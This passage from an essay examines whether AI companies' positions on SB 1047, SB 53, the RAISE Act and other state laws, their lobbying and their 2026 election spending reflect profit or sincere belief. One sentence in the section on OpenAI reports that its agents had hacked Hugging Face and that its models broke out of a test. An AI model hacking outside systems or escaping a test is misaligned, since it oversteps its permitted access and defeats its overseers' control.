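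The bill would therefore have been expensive for companies after a disaster and fairly cheap otherwise. Anthropic (2024) called the burden "feasible" in a letter to Governor Newsom, and pointed out that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had safety policies similar to the ones the bill required. The bill also might not have delayed releases much, since it set no waiting period, required no approval for releases, and let developers ignore the auditor's recommendations. But the attorney general could ask a court to step in before any harm occurred, and a developer might hold back a model for fear of lawsuits. On this reading of the text, a company that cared about revenue should have opposed the bill because of its liability, while a company that cared only about delay should have been only mildly worried.

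OpenAI's letter to Wiener opposing the bill is dated 21 August 2024, the same day as Anthropic's. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and a new state board, but its objection to them was that California would be in charge. It also predicted that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Leaving wouldn't have helped them much, because the law would still have applied to companies that left but kept doing business in California.

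Google and Meta also wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development, as ThePrint reported. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill.

Wiener had already made substantial concessions by then. His mid-August amendments removed the threat of perjury charges and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They also narrowed the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The original bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, and the amended bill asked only for "reasonable care". Anthropic had requested many of these changes and thought the result lay about halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. Several members of Congress from California acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design, in a letter published by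 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). OpenAI wrote its letter after the amendments, so the less costly terms had not won its support. The amended bill still included liability, but it also kept state control, which was OpenAI's stated objection.

The state Senate passed an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed by 30 to 9 the next day. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

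Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it selected models by the cost and size of their training and not by the danger they posed (Newsom, 2024). Smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted a solution based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

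He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with those who said California had no role in regulating risks to national security. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. But he began the message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state, so their interests were clearly on his mind.

### Open models and academic research

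The best public-benefit objection to SB 1047 concerned open models. Their developers publish the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and modify them. Academics depend on open models for research, including research on how to make AI safer, because they can't afford to train a frontier model themselves and can't look inside one that a company only rents out.

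Under SB 1047, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for modified versions of its model unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on changing them. A developer can't supervise the people who download its model or take the model back, so the simplest way to avoid liability would have been to stop publishing its models. The law would not have regulated universities directly, since none trains $100 million models, but it could have deprived them of the models they study. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill partly for this reason, and researchers at the University of California and Caltech wrote open letters against it. Li had a stake in the industry as co-founder of an AI start-up funded in part by Andreessen Horowitz, but anyone can check the argument without relying on her word.

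Supporters reasonably replied that the open models academics were using in 2024 fell below the threshold, so the loss to research would have begun only with larger models. The bill's requirement of reasonable care also didn't ban publication. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, publishing it would be an irreversible mistake, and the bill was meant to make developers consider that risk. The amount of research lost would have depended on how many models developers withheld needlessly, and nobody had a good estimate of that.

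This objection gives Meta, which published its most capable models at the time, a public-spirited reason to oppose the bill. Meta also had commercial reasons to want its models in wide use, so we can infer little about its motive from its opposition. The objection doesn't explain OpenAI's position well, because OpenAI kept its best models closed and its letter mentions open models only once, as something for federal authorities to weigh.

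### SB 53 and the cuts its opponents won

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework that explained how they managed catastrophic risk. They would report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. They would also have to publish a summary of their risk assessments for each new model, but could do so on the day of release. Employees who reported dangers would have legal protection.

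A rule like this delays almost nothing, so people who object only to delay should have had no quarrel with it. Lawmakers nevertheless made a series of cuts "to address opposition concerns", which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed shortly before the final votes:

| Provision | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
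| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Annual revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Made public | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Covered contractors | Covers only certain employees |

One of these cuts has a decent public justification, since publishing details of an unreleased model's dangers might help attackers. It's much harder to see how a maximum fine of $10 million, rather than the final $1 million, would have held back benefits such as new medicines. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

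The committee doesn't say who asked for which cut. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53. Three more, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. That association's members include Google and Meta. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), while OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025). A company can take no public position while its trade association asks for a smaller fine. Constantin later described SB 53 as a law that OpenAI had opposed, so either he overstated the matter or the company opposed it privately.

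Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, the feature he had given as his chief reason for the veto, and its main duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The main difference is that SB 53 dropped the liability, the audits and the power to intervene before a disaster, which would have cost the companies most. Newsom could reasonably say that a crude threshold does less damage when a law mostly requires disclosure, and that SB 53 followed the advice of experts he had appointed after the veto.

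### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act was tougher. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position but worried that such fines could endanger smaller companies. This was an odd complaint, because the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, attacked the bill, saying it would hurt America while its adversaries raced ahead.

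Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. The interest explanation would predict their support once the act cost them less, but removing the ban also removed a possible delay to AI's benefits. Their response would have been better evidence of their motives if Hochul had cut only the fines.

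Illinois went a little further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law has the same maximum fines as New York's, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins. From 2028, it also requires outside audits of frontier developers, the first such requirement in the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Trade groups criticised it over liability, unclear standards and effects on open-source work, according to Particle News.

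In 2024 OpenAI argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were a federal matter. It now supports SB 53 and SB 315, although both cover such weapons and leave enforcement to the state. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states agree on similar rules while the federal government works towards a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

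OpenAI may simply have changed its position because circumstances changed. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, as Anthropic had predicted in its 2024 letter, and three similar state laws are easier to comply with than three different ones. Still, if OpenAI's objection to state regulation had been decisive in 2024, it should have counted against SB 53 as well. The state laws that OpenAI came to support would all cost companies much less than SB 1047 would have.

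### Two laws that ask nothing of developers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate independent organisations that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for them, as Ramos reports. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that Anthropic had already endorsed both bills and that OpenAI announced its support in the hours before the signing.

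The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, though a victim could try to rebut that presumption in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces successive drafts, shows that legislators then dropped the presumption as well. The enacted scheme is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the state has until January 2028 to set it up.

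OpenAI and Anthropic's known endorsements of SB 813 came after the immunity had been removed. If they had campaigned for the immunity, that would have been good evidence for the interest explanation. The bill doesn't require developers to hire any of the new organisations, so endorsing it committed the two companies to nothing and reveals very little about their motives. The software trade association BSA still objected. It argued that policymakers should first establish where independent checks are necessary, and that the bill set few minimum qualifications for the organisations that would carry them out. The second objection is a good one, and addressing it would make the law stricter.

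### OpenAI and approval before release

OpenAI's position has changed most on rules that could delay a release. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the EU to soften the AI Act while Altman was touring the world to call for regulation. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. A high-risk label would have required testing, documentation and human oversight. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. OpenAI's argument had some merit, because a chatbot that suggests recipes doesn't pose the dangers that one screening job applicants can. But the label would have raised costs and might have caused delay, so either the perceived benefits of AI or the profit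 motive could explain the lobbying.

In May 2023, Altman proposed to a US Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before release. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the rules should be "capability-based", applying to models according to what they can do. The request included common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

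Altman's answers are as easy to explain by commercial interest as by sincere belief. On the commercial explanation, OpenAI was far ahead in 2023, so a licence would have kept others out. By 2025 its rivals had caught up, and needing approval would have slowed it down. By September 2026 its agents had hacked Hugging Face and, as The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it needed to look responsible. The weakness of this explanation is that it would have worked equally well if Altman had given his answers in the opposite order. On the sincere explanation, he worried about the risk, came to fear clumsy officials and Chinese competition more, and then watched his own models break out of a test.

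The September 2026 request was for tests that a model must pass before release. Such tests would delay both revenue and public benefits, so both explanations, applied to the text alone, predict that OpenAI would oppose them. Only a month earlier, it had opposed the Massachusetts reviews, even though they gave the state no power to halt development. Its stated preference for one national rule could account for the difference, and so could a wish to have Congress override Massachusetts. There was also no bill yet, and supporting a principle commits a company to much less than supporting specific legislation.

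On the same day, OpenAI backed four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Two were SB 813 and AB 1405, and the others concerned children's use of companion chatbots and screening against AI-enabled biological threats. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's request in August to strengthen SB 53 broke with the assumption that companies always want less regulation. It also cited an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the intention.

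### The positions side by side

Except for the judgement of their size, the costs and delays below come from the texts of the bills. This section uses the version of SB 1047 amended in August 2024 and the signed version of the RAISE Act.

| Law | Cost to developers | Likely delay to useful products | Main reasons given for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | High after a disaster, moderate otherwise | Small for closed models, possibly large for open ones | For: honest safety plans, better incentives. Against: a federal matter, slower innovation, harm to open models |
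| SB 53 | Low | Almost none | For: better public information. Against: state-by-state rules, harm to start-ups |
| RAISE Act | Low | Almost none | For: common standards. Against: weakens America against its rivals |
| SB 315 | Low, rising with audits in 2028 | Little | For: checks that companies keep their word. Against: liability, unclear standards |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | None unless a developer volunteers | None | For: competent auditors. Against: premature, few qualifications required |
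| Massachusetts reviews | Moderate | Some | For: direct tests of dangerous models. Against: confusion, slower release of defensive tools |

A dash in the next table means that the company has no known public position. Its trade association may still have lobbied.

| Law | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Leaned in favour | Raised concerns | Raised concerns | Musk in favour | Opposed |
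| SB 53 | No endorsement | Backed | – | No public opposition | – | Critical |
| RAISE Act | Backed | Critical of first version, then backed | – | – | – | Opposed first version |
| SB 315 | Backed | Backed | – | – | – | – |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Backed | Backed | – | – | – | – |
| Massachusetts reviews | Opposed | Backed | Opposed | – | – | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained their positions at length, whereas Google, Meta and xAI have mostly said little publicly or let others speak for them. Any conclusion about "the industry" therefore rests largely on two companies and some trade associations.

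### Why Anthropic and Musk backed rules

Anthropic gave three main reasons for leaning towards SB 1047. The bill would make companies adopt safety plans and tell the truth about them, since nothing then stopped a developer from misleading the public about its tests. It would link developers' liability to the quality of their plans, which would give them a reason to prevent misuse. It would also push them to invest in the science of reducing risk. After SB 53 became law, Clark said it would provide better data about AI systems and the companies that build them (Fortune, 2025).

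Anthropic's position may also have served its commercial interests. It already had a safety policy, and it complained in its letter that some companies still had none, so the bill would have cost it little and its less careful rivals more. Anthropic sells largely to businesses, and a reputation for caution probably helps it win customers and recruit researchers. But it had also persuaded Wiener to narrow the state's power to intervene before a disaster, and it still objected to "overly expansive" protections for whistleblowers.

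But OpenAI and Google had similar safety policies, by Anthropic's account, and would have faced the same liability. Someone predicting the companies' positions from the bill's costs would have expected all three to take the same side, but they split over SB 1047 and again over the Massachusetts reviews. A reputation for safety may be worth more to Anthropic than to OpenAI, but that claim needs evidence other than Anthropic's support for safety laws, such as customers who say they chose Anthropic for that reason.

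Musk's support for SB 1047 is even harder to explain by self-interest. In August 2024, two days before the Assembly voted, he wrote on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. It would have applied to his company xAI, which hadn't published a safety framework and so had more work to do to comply than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. He had been calling for AI regulation for many years. He was also suing OpenAI that summer and trying to catch up with it, and a law that slowed the leaders could have helped him, though it would have slowed xAI as well. His endorsement was only a post on a website he owned, which took little effort and lost him the goodwill of some investors. Still, if he had considered only xAI's costs, he would have had reason to oppose the bill.

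### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Opponents of these laws often say that safety rules protect large companies from small ones. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said after SB 53 was signed that the law risked squeezing out start-ups and entrenching the biggest companies. The economics behind the claim are sound, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. If a safety team and its paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion.

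Legislators wrote the thresholds to avoid protecting large developers from smaller competitors. Under SB 53, a company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework, however large its models are. It does have to report serious incidents and publish a short report that lists such things as each model's release date, languages and intended uses. If large developers had expected SB 1047 to protect their business, they would have had reason to support it. Instead, OpenAI opposed it, and Google and Meta complained about it. They evidently didn't expect to profit from the law, whatever it might have done to competition.

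A defender of the claim can point to real but indirect harms. Start-ups that build on open models would suffer if those models disappeared, and a company close to the threshold might prefer not to grow past it. But these harms aren't evidence that incumbents asked for the rules. Andreessen Horowitz sounds like a champion of small firms, but it has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as in start-ups.

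The suspicion is more plausible for OpenAI's proposal of September 2026. A company with thousands of employees can arrange tests before release more easily than a new rival. Rules based on capability would also cover models that were cheap to train, including open ones that undercut OpenAI's prices. Newsom's veto message gives a good safety reason for the same design, since cheap models can be dangerous too. Whether such a law protected the public or OpenAI would depend on details such as who runs the tests, how long they take and whether a small developer has to pay for them.

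### Rules built from the companies' own methods

Companies can also influence a law by supplying the methods it relies on. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, took their framework from a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed how file-sharing software helped its makers get around copyright. Wu distinguished avoiding a law from changing it, and treated change mainly as a matter of lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technology can influence legislation as lobbying does. When a developer designs its own safety tests and promises to act on the results, it becomes the technical authority on the subject, and legislators find it natural to leave the details to the industry. They cite a European example, a submission in which Google urged regulators to prioritise privacy technologies and added that these would make it hard to show that it met the draft AI Act's requirements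 for datasets.

Their theory fits the American state laws rather well. SB 53 tells developers to publish and follow a safety framework but sets no standard for its contents. The Illinois auditors check whether companies keep to "their own standards", according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A developer that supports such a law is agreeing to do what it has already decided to do. The AI Now Institute similarly argued that companies were happy to work with the government's AI Safety Institute but fought SB 1047, which would have imposed basic documentation and review.

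Yew and Judge's argument has two weaknesses. They say they don't claim that the safety methods fail, so a law built on those methods might still protect people. Their theory also makes companies seem more uniform than they are. They begin with Amodei's remark that the immaturity of AI safety science is a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But in the same letter he went on to say that this immaturity also showed the value of making companies invest in the science, and he counted this among the advantages of SB 1047. Anthropic has since also backed the Massachusetts reviews, which don't depend on the developer's own guidelines.

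### Which cases tell the explanations apart

Some of these cases are consistent with either motive. Meta had both a commercial and a public-interest reason to oppose SB 1047. SB 813 and AB 1405 require so little of developers that a company with either motive might support them.

The cuts to SB 53 are the clearest evidence for the profit-motive explanation. The provisions would have cost companies money but caused almost no delay, and industry groups fought the bill until legislators removed them. Someone worried only about slower cures would have had no reason to want a smaller fine. However, these groups represent many companies, and the frontier developers may not have asked for every cut.

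OpenAI's record on state laws supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It opposed the expensive bill and accepted the cheaper ones, even though its stated objection, that states shouldn't regulate such risks, applied to all of them. Its opposition to reviews in Massachusetts fits the pattern, but the reviews might also have delayed useful products. Its support for audits in Illinois is a small exception, but these audits were easier to support because they don't begin until 2028 and check the company against its own rules.

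Anthropic's positions on SB 1047 and the Massachusetts reviews, and Musk's on SB 1047, count against the interest explanation, at least if it considers only a bill's costs. They give little support to the benefits explanation either, since it explains why people resist regulation. They suggest that leaders' beliefs about the danger can change which side a company takes when the costs are similar.

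OpenAI's call for national rules could still test whether self-interest explains its positions, if predictions are written down before Congress settles on a text. One bill might require real testing before release and leave states free to go further. It would cost OpenAI money and give it no relief from regulation in Massachusetts, so if the company backed it, the interest explanation would be hard to defend. Another bill might override state laws and let developers grade their own tests. A company guided by revenue would be expected to support that bill, and if OpenAI did so while opposing the first, its September request would look much more self-interested.

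## What lobbying and election money bought

Politicians want jobs and votes as well as industry money, so the interest explanation can apply to them in several ways. Blaming the money requires evidence that lobbying or election spending changed what politicians did, and that evidence is thin for 2025 and 2026. Congress refused the industry's biggest request, a ban on state AI laws, and the industry's most expensive attack on a candidate may not have decided the race. But stopping a law takes less influence than passing one, and some kinds of influence leave almost no record.

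### What companies disclose about lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. For July to September 2026, Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record (Infobae, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more than the three combined, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

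| Federal lobbying, $ million | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.57 | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.69 | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | about 1.4 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | just over 1 | nearly 2 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | under 1 | 1.2 | 1.53 |

Most of the earlier figures come from two Axios articles, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The last column's entries for Google and Microsoft are based on UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which reports that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and that Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021.

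Published totals don't always match. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the summer total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the three companies' own declarations add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two use the one in the lobbying law. This makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the published total is higher than the sum of their declarations. More likely, the larger total also includes reports from the outside firms that the companies hire. A company is supposed to include its payments to those firms in its own total, so adding both would count some money twice. Google's totals vary because its parent company, Alphabet, files through several subsidiaries,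 according to JBizNews' *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (2026), and a count that includes them all will be higher than Google's own.

Even a correct total wouldn't show what the company had asked for. In its report for January to March 2026, Anthropic (2026) declared $1.56 million, named seven lobbyists and said they had contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. It listed subjects from export controls and safety standards to health care and the Census Bureau's budget, but it didn't have to say how much it spent on each or whether it supported or opposed any of the bills. It did have to list its lobbyists' recent government jobs, which show that the company was paying for people with contacts in government. One lobbyist had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another had been a congressman's deputy chief of staff until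 two months before the period ended.

The reports also cover only federal lobbying. The clearest sign of industry influence so far is the series of cuts California's legislature made to SB 53, and the table doesn't include any spending on that bill.

The amounts are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, according to Infobae. At that valuation, a rule that lowered its value by 0.1% would cost its owners $1.4 billion. Spending $1.53 million to prevent the rule would pay off if it reduced the chance of the rule by about 0.11 percentage points. Companies therefore have good reason to lobby even if lobbying rarely works, so their spending isn't evidence that it works.

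Industry supplies most of the AI lobbyists. Companies and their trade associations made up 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a count by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. That is roughly what Olson's theory of small, concentrated groups predicts. But the list includes banks, hospitals and software firms that buy AI, and they don't all want what the frontier developers want.

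### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of super PACs with a non-profit arm, Build American AI, that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors. Its founders copied the model from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC had spent heavily against hostile candidates in 2024. The main donors were the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's two founders. The network wanted a single national framework for AI, which would in practice stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

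Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First in response. It supports disclosure rules for frontier developers and opposes preemption. HR NEWS (2026), drawing on an analysis by The Intercept, reported that Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money and that Anthropic gave millions more, reportedly $20 million, to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may limit election spending less than it appears to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees up more of its remaining money for candidates.

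Both networks claimed success in November. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, with two races undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law.

The totals the press reported after the vote are much larger than the spending for and against candidates shown in Federal Election Commission (FEC) records. The table compares them, using The Intercept's analysis of FEC records up to 26 October, eight days before the election.

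| $ million | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported total after the election | at least 54 | over 63 (own count) |
| Primaries, FEC records | 27.4 | about 23.3 |
| General election to 26 October, FEC records | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Not in those records | at least 19 | about 39 |

Late advertising explains some of the difference. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only about $2.3 million in competitive general-election races, but its spending on one such candidate, Darline Graham in South Carolina, eventually passed $4.1 million. Salaries and fundraising cost money too. Much of the rest probably went through the non-profits, which don't have to report AI policy advertisements to the FEC if the advertisements don't urge a vote for or against someone. Build American AI alone announced a $10 million campaign for a national rule that would override state laws (Lau, Tolentino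 and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Public First's claim is harder to check because the records cover less than half of it.

Both networks were among the top single-issue outside groups in the election, according to NDTV Profit, but others spent far more. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million. Musk's companies include a frontier AI developer, but he also cares about many other issues, so not all of his spending should be counted as AI money.

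### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for an open seat in Congress from Manhattan. The network said that his bill would slow American progress and help China. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had about 39% and Bores about 35%.

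The network spent about $8 million against Bores, but Public First spent more to help him. NDTV Profit puts the amount at $15 million, and totals based on FEC records put it at $13.2 million. Lasher also had $10 million from a super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, and endorsements from Bloomberg, Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman. Including the Bloomberg money, about $18 million went to defeating Bores and $13 million to $15 million to electing him. With that much money on each side and the party establishment behind Lasher, his four-point margin can't be used to determine how much the industry's spending affected the result.

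The attack may even have helped Bores. He was a little-known legislator before a group of billionaires named him as their first target. Many observers told The Intercept that the attack let him run as an enemy of the AI industry, and he said the spending had made AI a bigger issue. But Bores lost, so he had good reason to describe his opponents' money as wasted.

Even if the advertisements decided the race, they will affect policy only if Lasher votes differently on AI than Bores would have. They didn't change the RAISE Act, which Hochul had signed six months earlier.

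The purpose may have been to frighten other legislators. A politician who sees a colleague lose his seat after an $8 million campaign might drop a bill, and no record would show it. The visible evidence so far suggests that legislators were not deterred. In the months after the primary, Illinois adopted a law stricter in some respects than New York's, and Newsom signed two bills on auditors. The sponsors of the California and Colorado laws won seats in Congress. But the governors of Illinois and California were not candidates in the Manhattan race, and the legislators most open to intimidation are probably members of Congress who never introduced an AI safety bill.

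The campaign hurt Leading the Future's own fundraising. After the primary, OpenAI's employees objected strongly to Greg Brockman's support for the network, and he backed out of a second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. The network had announced $140 million in commitments at the start and still had $34 million shortly before the election. According to The Intercept, it cut back sharply once its leaders saw how the public felt about data centres and AI.

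Graham's defeat was the clearest failure. She was the Republican candidate for the Senate in a heavily Republican state, and hers was the main competitive race in which the network spent money. The network may have thought the seat was safe, in which case it was backing a likely winner rather than seriously trying to change the result.

### Why win rates prove little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These rates don't show that Leading the Future's money worked better, because groups choose which candidates to support. Suppose, with invented odds, that 40 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats and had a 97% chance of winning, and that the other eight had an even chance. About 43 would then be expected to win without any spending by the network, slightly more than the 41 who actually won.

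The opposite can happen to a group that enters difficult races. If Public First's 17 candidates each started with a 40% chance, about seven should win without help. If the group's money raised each chance to 55%, two or three more should win. That would be a large effect, but the group would still have a worse record than its rival. Luck alone would typically move the total by about two wins in either direction, so ten victories wouldn't prove that the money helped.

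Votes in Congress pose a similar problem. A member who opposes AI regulation and received $500,000 from Leading the Future may have opposed it all along, and the network may have chosen them for that reason. Showing influence would require a comparison. Researchers could check whether members who received money changed position afterward more often than similar members who received none. They could also compare close primaries in which a network spent heavily with close primaries in which it considered spending but did not.

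Steven Levitt (1994) studied House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' personal qualities changed little between races, which made the effect of spending easier to isolate, and he found that it was very small. Those elections were decades ago and were contests between parties. Advertising may well matter more in a primary, where voters can't rely on party labels. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three quarters of them, donations had no statistically significant effect or seemed to have the opposite of the expected effect.

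Donations seem to buy access. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked congressional offices for meetings and told a randomly chosen subset that the people attending were donors. Those offices were three to four times as likely as the others to send the member of Congress or a senior aide. This gives the network a sensible reason to support candidates who will win anyway, since it wants access to them rather than a change in who holds the seat.

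Access didn't bring agreement in at least two cases. The Leading the Future network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the network supported with nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness, which is closer to its position, but he may have held that view before the network supported him.

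### Preemption as a test of results

A ban on state AI laws is the best available test of what the industry's money achieved, because many companies openly asked for it and Congress voted on it. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes such preemption as a dominant subject of AI lobbying in 2025. In March of that year, OpenAI proposed that the government exempt developers from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from work on AI that year, though much of that work concerned other subjects.

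In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium, which suggests that the industry's influence was not decisive. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, who led the effort for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he knew he would lose. Still, he couldn't find a majority in a Republican Senate. Child-safety groups had opposed the moratorium, as had Republican governors who wanted to keep their states' powers. The developers were also divided, since Amodei had publicly argued against it.

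The industry then turned to the president. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Public Citizen notes that the order followed the failure of Cruz's provision. Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so states could keep theirs if they were willing to risk being sued and losing the money.

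Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and the Illinois law and the California bills followed in 2026. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), citing an interview in the Financial Times, reported that Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, said in July 2026 that the industry had clearly lost the fight to make Congress bar state laws. The fight over whether states or Washington should regulate AI was still going on at the November election, and the new Congress will include several members who won with Public First's help.

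Kak added that it had nevertheless been a good quarter for the companies, because very little else had changed. She thinks lobbying led the government to prefer soft signals over enforceable rules. This is possible, but she gives no example of an official who changed course. She also worked on AI at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and now runs an organisation that campaigns for stricter rules. Officials had their own reasons to prefer discretion to a law, and the June export controls on Anthropic's models were not the kind of result that lobbying was meant to produce.

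Lobbying and election money can more easily be used to block a federal law than to pass one. A safety bill has to pass the House, usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and then has to avoid a veto, so 41 senators are usually enough to stop it. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 Senate votes. An industry that wants no federal law can therefore get that result even if it loses most of its public battles.

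The same obstacle protects the states, however, because preemption normally needs 60 votes as well. (The 2025 attempt used a budget procedure that required only a simple majority, but it still failed.) Neither side has been able to pass a national law, so states have set the rules. Companies opposed to any regulation got less than they wanted, but the state laws are considerably weaker than the original bills. The companies' influence is easier to see in the negotiations over those bills than in any election.

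### Agendas, experts and public comments
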